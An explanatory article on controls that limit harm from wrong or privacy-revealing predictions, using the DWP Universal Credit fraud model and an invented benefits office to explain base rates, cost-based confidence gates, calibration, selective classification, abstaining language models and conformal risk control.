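# Built-in controls that detect and limit harm from wrong or privacy-violating predictions

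## How a wrong prediction causes harm, and where controls can act

A predictive system is software that uses patterns in past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one, such as whether a patient has a disease or a claim is fraudulent. Welfare agencies, banks, hospitals and online platforms use such systems to help decide whom to pay, treat, flag or suspend. Some of the estimates are wrong, and some correct ones expose facts that people had kept private. Built-in controls are parts of the system that limit this harm while it runs. They include rules that hold back doubtful predictions, staff who check them, caps on how many actions the software may take, and mathematical limits on what its outputs can reveal. Each control slows the system, adds work for staff or reduces accuracy.

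### From input to consequence

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a predictive system to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes what happens to a request. The software takes data from the live claim (the input) and returns a probability that the request is fraudulent (the score). A cut-off (the threshold) separates high-risk requests from the rest. High-risk requests go to an employee (the action), who approves or declines them, and the claimant gets the money or goes without (the consequence). A graphic in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows much the same steps, with payment on hold during the review and the reviewer's finding fed back to the algorithm as new training data.

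A wrong score harms nobody until a person or a program acts on it, and the action largely determines how bad the harm is. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that honest claimants whose requests the model flagged waited a median of one day longer for their money. If the software had stopped their whole benefit because of those scores, the same errors could have left them unable to pay their rent.

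In this invented example, a benefits office scores 10,000 claims each month from people already receiving a benefit. The score p is the probability that the claimant is ineligible. The office can pay, suspend payment, or send the claim to a caseworker. The example assigns invented losses of 20 units to a wrongful suspension, 5 to a wrongful payment, 1 to a human review and 0 to a correct decision. It also assumes that payments continue during a review, although The Guardian reported that DWP's did not.

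### False positives, false negatives and base rates

The office's model can wrongly label an eligible claimant ineligible (a false positive) or an ineligible claimant eligible (a false negative). The number of each error depends on both the model and the base rate, which is the share of all claimants who are actually ineligible.

Suppose the base rate is 3%, so 300 of the 10,000 claimants are ineligible. The model flags 80% of them, or 240 people, and misses 60. It also flags 5% of the 9,700 eligible claimants, or 485 people. About two in three of the 725 flagged claimants are therefore eligible. If the base rate were 10%, the same model would flag 800 ineligible claimants and 450 eligible ones, and the eligible share would fall to 36%.

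With the same scores, the month's total cost depends on what the office does with the list. If the software suspends all 725 people, the cost is 485 × 20 for the wrongful suspensions plus 60 × 5 for the missed cases, or 10,000 units. Ignoring the model and paying everybody would cost 1,500. Sending the 725 cases to caseworkers would cost 725 for the reviews plus 300 for the missed cases, or 1,025. This last figure assumes that caseworkers make no mistakes, though real ones do.

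Published figures often omit the base rate. DWP found fraud 2.9 times as often among the requests its model flagged as in a random sample. The department says it drew high-risk and low-risk requests into that sample "in equal proportions", which presumably means at equal rates, because the ratio could not exceed 2 if half the sample were high-risk. The ratio shows that the model does better than chance, but not how many of the flagged claimants were honest. If 1% of all requests were fraudulent, 97 of every 100 flagged claimants would be honest; if 20% were, 42 would be. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, conceded that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests. He reported that staff had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. Trendall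 (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, put that at less than 0.2% of applications. This figure is a lower bound on the fraud rate, because it counts only fraud that the model flagged and an employee then confirmed.

A second DWP programme reviews existing Universal Credit claims. Only 21% of these reviews turn up a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. DWP is now testing a model to choose which claims to review, and a useful model would have to raise that share.

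False negatives are harder to count than false positives, because an office that reviews only flagged claims never sees the ones the model wrongly passed. A model retrained on those reviews will not learn from those errors either. DWP therefore also sends some low-risk requests to its staff, and it withholds the risk rating so that they cannot simply agree with the model.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

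Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, treats every error alike. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), points out that if 90% of incoming email is spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but useless. Similarly, if 3% of claimants are ineligible, the benefits office can be 97% accurate by paying every claim, but it catches none of the ineligible ones. Two other models, both hypothetical, are also 97% accurate because they make the same number of errors, but in a different mix.

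| Rule | Wrongful suspensions | Wrongful payments | Accuracy | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 0 | 300 | 97% | 1,500 |
| Model A | 50 | 250 | 97% | 2,250 |
| Model B | 250 | 50 | 97% | 5,250 |

Model B causes more than twice as much harm as Model A, but a report that gave only their accuracy would not show this difference. The ranking also depends on who decides how much harm each type of error causes. If a finance ministry scored a wrongful payment at 20 and a wrongful suspension at 5, Model A would have the higher total harm, at 5,250 compared with 2,250 for Model B.

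Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, trace this problem to the way engineers train models. Standard training looks for the model h with the lowest risk, R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], where X is the data about a case, Y the true answer, and L a penalty for the distance between the prediction and the truth. L is usually an abstract measure of error that ignores who is affected. A suspension that only annoys someone with savings may lead to eviction for someone without, so a penalty that tracked harm would have to depend on X as well. Their example is a system that screened poor rural households in India applying for solar panel loans. The applicant wants approval regardless of the data, the lender wants to approve only people likely to repay, and society wants equal treatment of religious and caste groups. Using applicants' surnames, which in that region indicate religion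 and caste, raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the outcome less fair.

Varshney and Alemzadeh also reserve the word "harm" for outcomes above some threshold of severity, which excludes misdirected advertisements and most spam-filter errors. The threshold helps in deciding where controls are worthwhile. It suits a benefits office less well, because losses too small to count in one case can add up to a large loss across thousands. Their distinction between risk and uncertainty applies better there. Risk is the expected loss when the odds are known, while epistemic uncertainty means not knowing the odds, as when a claimant resembles nobody in the training data. The model will still score that claimant, but the score may be nearly meaningless.

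### Two privacy harms

A prediction can also do harm by being right, and in privacy the word "violation" covers two different things.

A model can leak information about the people whose records trained it. An attacker who already has someone's record can query the model and look for signs in its answers that the record was used in training. If a benefits office trained its model only on claims it had investigated, correctly guessing that a person's record was used reveals that the person was once under investigation.

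The other is sensitive inference about the person the model is scoring. From thousands of other people's claims, a model might learn that some pattern of dates and addresses tends to accompany an undeclared partner or a pregnancy, and then apply the pattern to a claimant who has mentioned neither. It can do this even if her record is not in the training data, so deleting that record would not help her. A more accurate model reveals more about her, and a wrong inference adds false information to her file.

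Specialists disagree about whether inference can violate privacy. Experts in cryptography and differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a system's output) argued that it does not in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a reply to a working paper on the 2020 US census. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a reason for this view. If a privacy test compares what an attacker knows before and after a data release, anything learned from the data counts as a violation, including the general finding that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy instead compares the release with what would have been released without the person's record. General findings pass this test because they would have emerged anyway.

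Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, object that accurate reasoning from other people's records can still disclose private information about an individual, and they study how much is disclosed by answers that satisfy the guarantee. The two positions are factually compatible, because differential privacy limits leakage and was never meant to stop inference. A claimant whose caseworker learns of her pregnancy from a score is harmed whether or not that inference is called a disclosure, and the remedy has to come from limits on what the model may predict, which data it may use and who sees the result.

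### Where each control acts

Most controls sit at a particular point between input and consequence, though monitoring watches the whole path.

| Control | Where it acts | What it does in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget | On training and on the answers the system gives out | Sets the total privacy loss allowed, after which the system must stop answering |
| Confidence gate | Between score and action | Lets the software act only on claims it is confident enough about |
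| Human review | Between score and action, on claims the gate holds back | Has a caseworker decide in place of the software |
| Action cap | At the action | Stops automatic suspensions after a fixed number in a day |
| Monitoring | Across many cases, over weeks or months | Compares recent claims, scores and outcomes with earlier ones and raises an alarm |
| Fallback | After another control has stopped the model | Switches to a simpler procedure, such as paying all claims and checking a random sample |

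*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to predict, assigns separate costs to a correct prediction, a wrong one and a refusal. The benefits office uses the same scheme but splits the cost of a wrong prediction in two.

Testing before launch can show the office whether a model is good enough on average, but it doesn't protect a claimant whose score is wrong once the model is live. ICO's *Statistical accuracy* recommends that organisations compare error rates with documented tolerances, try the system on new data and have senior management sign off the results. Appeals come after the consequence. They can restore a benefit, but they can't undo the weeks a claimant spent without it, and they reach only people who know that they can appeal and manage to do so. DWP gives claimants the ordinary route of appeal, with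 no separate process for cases that the model flagged. Successful appeals can also be used in monitoring as evidence that the model is making mistakes.

### Four engineering strategies

Engineers in older fields have long categorized safety measures by how they work, and Varshney and Alemzadeh apply four of those categories to machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes the hazard, such as by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. One recommendation for models is to use rules that people can read and inputs that actually cause the outcome. IBM built a model with readable rules to predict which employees would resign. The rules revealed a pattern that came from temporary contract terms at a company IBM had acquired, and that would not have held in future. A benefits office could apply the same idea to the action that follows a prediction, by giving its software no power to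 suspend anyone's benefits.

Safety margins and safety factors, together called "safety reserves", leave room between the expected load on a structure and the load that would break it. A model's designers can similarly plan for live cases to differ from the training data more than they expect. They can also limit unequal harm, for instance by requiring that the expected harm to a protected group be at most 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else.

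Safe failure means that a system stays safe when it stops doing its job, as an electrical fuse does. Varshney and Alemzadeh class the confidence gate as a safe failure because a model that declines to predict hands the case to a person. They warn, however, that many models report low confidence only near the boundary between two answers, and that the boundary's position is a guess where training data are sparse. One IBM employee in Australia, for example, had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled nobody else in the data. They recommend inspecting such rare cases manually, whatever the confidence score. An action cap works much like a fuse, and so does a privacy budget that stops the system from answering once it is spent. Review is a safe failure only if waiting is safe, which it is not for a claimant who has no savings and whose payment is suspended.

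Procedural safeguards, such as audits, staff training and posted warnings, lie outside the system's core function. Monitoring is a procedural safeguard if it only sends a report to a manager, but it becomes a form of safe failure if its alarm activates a fallback.

The controls can also interfere with one another. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, found that many methods for deciding when a model should abstain from predicting work less well under differential privacy, although one that compares versions of the model saved during training remained effective. An office that adds differential privacy to a working system therefore has to retest how the system decides when to abstain.

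## Confidence scores and confidence gates

A confidence gate compares each case's confidence score with a threshold to determine which cases the software may decide. The gate is only as reliable as the score, and a score that looks like a probability may not match how often the predictions are correct.

### Where the scores come from

Most classifiers, which are models that choose among labels, produce a score in the course of choosing. A neural network computes a raw number (a logit) for each possible label. The softmax function then converts the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

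p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If the logits are 2 for "ineligible" and 0 for "eligible", the softmax outputs are 0.88 and 0.12. The larger output usually serves as the confidence score. It requires no extra computation, but softmax turns any logits into numbers that look like probabilities, so a score of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean that the model is right 88% of the time.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe decision trees that base their confidence in a prediction on the mix of labels among the training cases in the same branch. They also describe ensembles, which are groups of models that perform the same task. Confidence in a case is low if the models disagree about it. Training five models takes about five times as much computation as training one. Rabanser's method mostly avoids this extra computation by comparing saved versions of a single model.

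A language model uses softmax to give each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the first token of the model's answer can serve as a confidence score. Longer answers are harder to score, partly because many different sentences can express the same answer. An organization can also ask the model how sure it is. The model generates "90%" the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the organization has to check these percentages against how often its answers are correct, as it would any other score.

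### Calibration and ranking

Scores are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that 90% of predictions with a score of 0.9 are correct. They rank well if predictions with higher scores are more likely to be correct. Scores can have either property without the other. If 3% of claimants are ineligible, a model that gives every claim a 0.03 chance of ineligibility is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish one claim from another. Halving every score from a model that ranks claims perfectly leaves the ranking intact, but the scores no longer match the frequencies.

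The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts cases into bins by score, then finds the difference between each bin's average score and its share of correct predictions. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by bin size.

A low ECE can hide errors in the few cases that matter most. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) used a model to assign 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a collection of patient records, to 12 care pathways. The ECE was only 0.032, yet the model was right on 86% of the 424 stays with scores between 0.65 and 0.82, so those scores were all too low. They barely affected the average because more than half of the stays had scores below 0.30.

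The property an organization needs from its confidence scores depends on how it sets its gate. If caseworkers have time for 300 reviews a month, the benefits office can send them the 300 claims with the lowest confidence, and it needs only a good ranking. If the office instead compares the expected loss from each action, it needs calibrated probabilities, at least near its thresholds.

### Setting a gate by cost

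C. K. Chow, who had worked on machines that recognize written characters, published the standard rule for setting a gate by cost in 1970. The rule is to work out the expected loss from each possible action and choose the smallest. For a claim with probability p of being ineligible, the benefits office's invented losses give:

- **Pay:** 5p, because the payment is wrong with probability p.
- **Suspend:** 20(1 − p), because the suspension is wrong with probability 1 − p.
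- **Review:** 1, provided that the caseworker never makes a mistake.

Without review, suspending costs less than paying when 20(1 − p) < 5p, or p > 0.80. With review, the office can minimize cost by paying when 5p < 1, or p < 0.20, suspending when 20(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.95, and reviewing the claims in between.

In the office's example month, 240 of the 725 flagged claimants were ineligible. Suppose that the model's scores are calibrated and fall into five groups:

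| Score p | Claims | Ineligible | Loss per claim if paid | Loss per claim if suspended | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 (not flagged) | 9,275 | 60 | 0.03 | 19.87 | Pay |
| 0.10 | 380 | 38 | 0.50 | 18.00 | Pay |
| 0.40 | 225 | 90 | 2.00 | 12.00 | Review |
| 0.90 | 70 | 63 | 4.50 | 2.00 | Review |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | 4.90 | 0.40 | Suspend |

Reviewing all 725 flagged claims costs 1,025 units. Chow's rule reduces the total to 805: 490 for 98 wrongful payments, 295 for reviews and 20 for one wrongful suspension. Most of the saving comes from paying 380 flagged claimants without a check, since each review would cost 1 unit to prevent an expected loss of 0.5. If the office had no caseworkers and used the single cut-off of 0.80, the month would cost 1,100.

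More generally, let a be the cost of a wrongful suspension, b the cost of a wrongful payment and r the cost of a review. The office pays claims that score below r/b and suspends those that score above 1 − r/a. Review is worthwhile only if r < ab/(a + b), which is 4 units here. When r reaches 4, the two thresholds meet at 0.80 and no claims go to review. Caseworkers' mistakes raise the effective cost of a review, so they also narrow the range of scores sent to review.

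If the office used the hypothetical finance ministry's losses (20 for a wrongful payment and 5 for a wrongful suspension), it would pay only claims with scores below 0.05 and suspend those with scores above 0.80. A claimant with a score of 0.85 would then lose her benefit automatically, whereas under the original losses a caseworker would look at her claim first.

In the textbook version of Chow's rule, any error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two labels, where p is the probability of the positive label: choose the positive label if p > 1 − c, choose the negative label if p < c, and refer the case otherwise. Referral is never worthwhile if c is above 0.5, because guessing at random has a lower expected loss.

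The paper also points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities everywhere. If c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. The decision depends on which side of a threshold the true probability is on. If only 80% of the claims with a score of 0.97 were really ineligible, the benefits office would suspend them at an expected loss of 4 units each, compared with 1 unit for a review.

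*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore recommend Tortorella's method when a model only estimates its probabilities. Using past cases with known answers, an analyst plots the share of ineligible claimants that the model catches against the share of eligible ones that it wrongly flags, for every possible cut-off (an ROC curve). The analyst then picks the two cut-offs with the lowest total cost, which still requires someone to put numbers on the costs. The 2018 paper proposes a method that needs no cost figures and instead chooses the cut-offs to meet two limits on how many cases the system may refer.

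### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that pass the gate. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

coverage = cases that pass ÷ all cases

selective risk = mistakes among the cases that pass ÷ cases that pass

Under Chow's rule, the benefits office decides 9,705 of its 10,000 claims automatically and makes 99 mistakes, so its coverage is 97% and its selective risk is 1.0%. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the risk as well. The risk-coverage curve plots the two against each other for every possible threshold. Doku's hospital test gives these points on the curve:

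| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Mistakes avoided per 100 extra referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.2% | – |
| 0.2 | 84% | 61.3% | 86 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% | 71 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% | 47 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% | 18 |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 9 |

The last column is calculated from Doku's rounded figures and shows diminishing returns. The model would have assigned nearly all of the first referred stays incorrectly, but by the end most of the referred stays were ones it had assigned correctly. The 1.4% risk is also uncertain because it represents roughly one mistake in about 90 stays.

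*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts a result of Chow's that explains the decline. If a gate follows the textbook rule with exact probabilities, the cases right at its edge have an error probability of c. At c = 0.20, referring 100 more cases avoids about 20 mistakes, while at c = 0.05 it avoids about 5. Adding up these steps gives the share of all cases that the system decides wrongly:

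E(c) = ∫₀ᶜ λ dA(λ)

Here A(λ) is the coverage when the penalty for a referral is λ. An office could therefore calculate its error rate from its coverage without checking any outcomes, but the result would be wrong if the probabilities were wrong.

Doku considers the 64% accuracy at a threshold of 0.4 too low for clinical use. He thinks the 86% accuracy at 0.6 could plausibly be enough for low-risk decisions, such as confirming a standard follow-up after surgery. At that threshold, however, staff would still have to review 92% of the stays, so the gate would save little work.

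Like accuracy, selective risk in this form counts all mistakes equally. In the benefits office, claims with scores of 0.10 and 0.90 are equally uncertain, since the more likely answer has a 90% chance of being right in both groups. A gate set by coverage would treat both groups the same. Under Chow's rule, the office pays the first group and reviews the second, because a wrongful suspension counts as four times as bad as a wrongful payment.

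### Why real gates fall short of a perfect one

A perfect gate would accept all of a model's correct predictions before any of its wrong ones. If a model is right on 90% of cases, such a gate could decide 90% of them with no mistakes. At 95% coverage it would have to let some mistakes through, and its accuracy would be 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between this ideal accuracy and the accuracy of a real gate at the same coverage. They derive an upper limit on the gap with five parts:

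gap ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

| Part | Example from the benefits office | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the outcome (ε_Bayes) | Two claimants have identical records, but only one has an undeclared partner | Cleaner labels, if wrong records are the cause |
| Limits of the model (ε_approx) | A simple formula can't capture how rent, wages and household size interact | A more flexible model |
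| Ranking errors (ε_rank) | A wrong prediction gets a higher score than a right one | An ensemble, or a second model that predicts mistakes |
| Chance in small samples (ε_stat) | The office tests its gate on only 200 past claims | More cases with known outcomes |
| Imperfect training and changed conditions (ε_misc) | New benefit rules make old patterns misleading | Better training and more recent data |

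The fourth part shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so an office needs four times as many past claims to halve it. Some methods for choosing a threshold account for this chance variation and give a statistical guarantee.

The formula's five parts are more useful as a list of causes to investigate than as a measurement of how much each contributes. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the parts interact, since a more flexible model often ranks cases better too. The printed definition of the second part also seems to contain an error. It takes the difference between the probability that the prediction is correct and the probability of the positive label, which here means "ineligible". If a model correctly predicts that a certainly eligible claimant is eligible, those probabilities are 1 and 0, so the definition gives the largest possible error for a perfect prediction.

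Rabanser and Papernot's result about recalibration doesn't depend on that definition. Recalibration adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, and many methods, called monotone, do this without changing the order of the cases. Suppose three predictions have scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, and recalibration lowers them to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. A gate that accepts the top two will still accept the same two, with the same mistakes. Monotone recalibration therefore can't close the gap at any level of coverage.

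Recalibration can still greatly improve a gate whose threshold is set by cost. With a threshold of 0.95, two of these predictions would have passed before recalibration and none would pass afterwards. If the new scores are accurate, the gate was previously letting through cases it should have referred.

Some recalibration methods do change the order. Histogram binning gives the same score to every case within a range, so selection among them is random. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides all the logits by a constant T before applying softmax. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-label example in which one case's confidence falls from 0.576 at T = 1 to 0.411 at T = 3, while another's falls from 0.512 to 0.428 and moves ahead. They argue that such swaps are rare. With only two labels, as in the benefits office, temperature scaling can't reorder confidence scores.

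They tested four kinds of score on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, using three sizes of neural network. Temperature scaling consistently reduced the ECE compared with plain softmax scores but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most. A method that relabels uncertain examples during training helped slightly.

To check whether its confidence scores could rank predictions better, an organization can train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the scores do, the ranking can be improved. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, this kind of model offered little improvement on an easy set of images. On two harder sets, it clearly outperformed plain softmax scores but barely outperformed the ensembles.

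These controls assume that the organization runs the gate in good faith. Rabanser found that someone can manipulate uncertainty scores to deny people service while the model's accuracy stays high. A benefits office could artificially lower its model's confidence for a group of claimants it would rather not serve, and leave them waiting for reviews. Rabanser proposes calibration audits as part of the defence, because they compare the model's confidence with how often it is right. Even without manipulation, a gate can refer some groups for review more often than others.

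### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to refer a case. Ambiguity rejection is for cases where a model can't reliably tell the possible answers apart. Novelty rejection is for cases very different from anything in the training data.

More training data often doesn't resolve ambiguity. If the records don't show whether a claimant's partner lives with her, adding more records with the same omission won't help, although a caseworker could phone her and ask. More data can help with an unfamiliar case if it includes similar claimants, because the model lacks those examples.

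Low confidence scores mostly identify ambiguous cases, and a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar ones. To see why, imagine a model with a single input g, the amount in pounds by which a claimant's bank deposits in a month exceed her declared earnings:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 0.02g))

At g = 200 the score is 0.50, and at g = 400 it is 0.98. Suppose nobody in the training data had a difference above £500, and a freelance translator has a difference of £2,000 because she received an overdue payment for a year's work. The formula continues the trend from the smaller amounts and returns a score that differs from 1 only after 15 decimal places. The office would suspend her benefit even if it raised the threshold from 0.95 to 0.999. With a formula like this, the score becomes more extreme as the difference moves further from the training data in that direction.

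Most classifiers learn only how the answer depends on the data, written P(Y|X), and not how common each kind of case is, written P(X). Detecting unfamiliar cases therefore usually requires a separate model of P(X), such as one that measures how far a new claim is from the nearest training examples. An office can add this model to an existing system as a filter that runs before the main model. The filter doesn't measure where the main model makes mistakes, though, so it is a poor way to find ambiguous claims. To catch both unfamiliar and ambiguous claims, an office can refer a claim if either the filter or the confidence gate rejects it.

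The filter's own threshold is hard to set without examples of unfamiliar cases. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that some detectors never score a new case as more novel than the strangest training example. Such a detector would reject nothing if the threshold were high, and would reject ordinary training cases if it were low.

Rabanser and Papernot tested models on unfamiliar data in two experiments. In one, they distorted images with noise, blur and simulated weather. In the other, a model had to detect cancer in images from a hospital system that had contributed no training data. As the data differed more from the training data, the gaps widened and the models became confidently wrong. Rabanser and Papernot recommend pairing a gate with other safeguards, including ways to detect when the data has changed.

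### When a stricter gate helps

Raising the threshold doesn't always make the remaining decisions more accurate. Doku's theorem gives the exact condition under which it never makes them less accurate: for any two thresholds a and b, with a below b, the cases that score between a and b must be right no more often than the cases that score b or above. This is because accuracy above a is a weighted average of accuracy in those two groups, so removing the lower group can reduce accuracy only if that group was more accurate. Doku calls a range of scores that violates this condition an inversion zone.

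A simpler condition guarantees this one: of any two cases, the one with the higher score must be at least as likely to be right. An analyst can look for violations by calculating the correlation between scores and correctness and comparing accuracy across bins of scores. Neither check is conclusive, since a wide bin can hide a violation. Doku calls the conditions straightforward because they essentially require higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. They concern only accuracy, so a gate can satisfy them even if its reviews cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

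Doku explains why the conditions fail by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Structural uncertainty comes from a shortage of data, as with a new claimant who has no history. Contextual uncertainty comes from circumstances the model has no information about, such as a recent change in a person's life. Doku argues that the number of past records is a good guide to structural uncertainty but a poor guide to contextual uncertainty. For example, ten years of benefit claims reveal little about a claimant's current situation if her partner moved out last week.

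Doku tested this with MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. In one test, the model predicted the ratings of users who were not in its training data. In another, it was trained on early ratings and predicted later ones. The table shows the typical error in rating points after he removed the least confident predictions.

| Test | Confidence signal | None removed | 10% removed | 25% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
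| New users | Number of ratings for the film | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Later ratings | Number of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings | Random choice | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Later ratings | Recency and pace of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Later ratings | Agreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

The error fell steadily for new users. For later ratings, a gate that used the number of past ratings helped at first but then did worse than removing predictions at random. Agreement among five models worked best, though its error also rose slightly at one step. All the differences are small, and even the best result for later ratings reduced the error by only about 2%.

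Doku also tried updating the thresholds with recent data, but a stricter gate then increased the error at 14 steps, compared with 11 for fixed thresholds. This fits Rabanser and Papernot's finding, because new thresholds can't correct a score that ranks cases in the wrong order.

The other tests give uneven support. In the hospital data, accuracy rose through all five bands of confidence, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. Doku also reports success on three sets of online shopping and advertising data, but two of those tests show only that the models could rank likely buyers, not that more confident predictions were more likely to be right. They used the predicted probability of a purchase as the confidence score and checked whether people with higher scores bought more often, so a confident and correct prediction that someone would buy nothing counted as low confidence.

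One of those tests illustrates why the check is useful. When Doku chose the weights by hand, people in the lowest band bought more often than those in the middle band (9.3% compared with 6.9%). After he fitted a statistical model to the same inputs, the order was correct. He acknowledges that the evidence for failure under changing conditions comes mainly from the single MovieLens test, and that he ran no live experiments.

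### Do language models abstain when they should?

A language model can abstain by writing that it doesn't know, or software around the model can withhold an answer with a low confidence score. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue that most tests of scientific reasoning discourage both, because they score only whether an answer is correct. In Chow's terms, such a test penalizes a refusal as much as a mistake, so the best strategy is to answer every question, even by guessing.

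Researchers built a gate around six language models and tested it on two scientific datasets. SciFact contains claims to check against evidence, and PubMedQA contains yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. A language model splits each claim or question into smaller conditions and marks at least one as critical. A second, smaller model compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence and estimates how strongly the sentence supports or contradicts it. Fixed rules turn these estimates into an answer. For SciFact, a claim is refuted if any critical condition is contradicted, and it can be supported only if there is evidence for every critical condition.

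The confidence score comes from the same comparison. For each critical condition, the software takes the strongest support from any sentence, subtracts the strongest contradiction, and takes the absolute value. The confidence score is the largest of these values, and the system abstains if it falls below a threshold.

Abdaljalil and colleagues found that accuracy varied only modestly among the six models. Withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced the error rate when the models still answered a moderate share of the questions. The researchers concluded that knowing when the evidence is sufficient matters more than choosing the best model.

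Taking the largest result as the confidence score is questionable. Suppose a question has two critical conditions, one with strong support (0.95) and one with no evidence (0). The score would be 0.95, and under the rules for PubMedQA the system would answer "yes" with high confidence, although it had found no support for half of what it was meant to check. Using the smallest result would prevent this, but the system would abstain more often. The researchers also didn't calibrate the smaller model's estimates, so a user could set this gate by coverage but would need further work to set it by weighing the harm of wrong answers against that of abstentions.

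Rabanser and Papernot ran a smaller test on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, using the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, they measured the average gap to a perfect gate across all levels of coverage. Moving from the 4-billion-parameter version to the 12-billion-parameter version reduced this gap from 0.114 to 0.091 on one set and from 0.107 to 0.082 on the other. On the second set, the smaller model's gap was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 for the noisiest quarter, where abstaining would have been most useful. Both versions are small by 2026 standards, and multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of scoring longer answers.

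In both studies, software outside the language model decides when to abstain, so neither measures whether a model will decline by itself. Wen and colleagues, cited by Abdaljalil and colleagues, tested this by removing, replacing or adding background material in scientific questions and recording how often models declined to answer. The rate varied significantly with the model, the type of question and the wording of the prompt. An office that relies on instructing a language model to say when it is unsure would therefore have to test that instruction on its own cases, and again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

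## Thresholds with a guaranteed error limit

An office can test a gate on past cases and pick the loosest threshold that kept errors below 5%. Errors may still exceed 5% on future cases, because the threshold may have done well partly by luck. Several statistical methods account for that luck and set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on future errors. They need calibration data, which are past cases with known answers that the model was not trained on. ("Calibration" here means setting a threshold, not matching scores to frequencies.) The methods work with any model, since a poor one refers more cases.

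The benefits office already has suitable data because caseworkers check every claim its model flags. Suppose it builds a second model to settle some flagged claims without a caseworker and sets aside 499 checked claims for calibration. The claims and results in this example are invented.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The method outputs a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The office gives each calibration claim a misfit score, which measures how badly the true answer fits the model's output. The score could be 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. The cut-off is the 475th smallest of the 499 scores, because 475 is 95% of 500 (the 499 calibration claims plus the new one). For a new claim, the set includes every answer with a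 misfit score at or below the cut-off.

The method works because the new claim's misfit score is equally likely to rank in any of the 500 places, so it has a 475 in 500 chance of landing in the first 475. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 500 claims is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition, but claims from before and after a change in benefit rules don't. The office also couldn't calibrate on flagged claims and then apply the guarantee to unflagged ones.

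The office could act when the set contains one answer and refer the claim when it contains both. However, the 95% guarantee applies to all sets together, and a set with both answers can't be wrong. If 60% of sets contain both, all the mistakes fall in the other 40%, and as many as one in eight of those sets could be wrong. An office that wants to limit wrong automated decisions needs a rule based on the error rate among those decisions.

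### The conformal risk control rule

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has a maximum, B, and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The user sets a limit α on the average loss and takes the least restrictive threshold λ that satisfies

n/(n+1) × R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration cases and R(λ) is their average loss at threshold λ. If no threshold qualifies, the system refers every case.

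For the office, the loss is 1 if the software decides a claim wrongly, and 0 if it decides correctly or refers the claim. With n = 499, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the condition becomes:

(499/500) × R(λ) + 1/500 ≤ 0.05, so R(λ) ≤ 0.0481

The software may therefore make at most 24 mistakes on the 499 claims.

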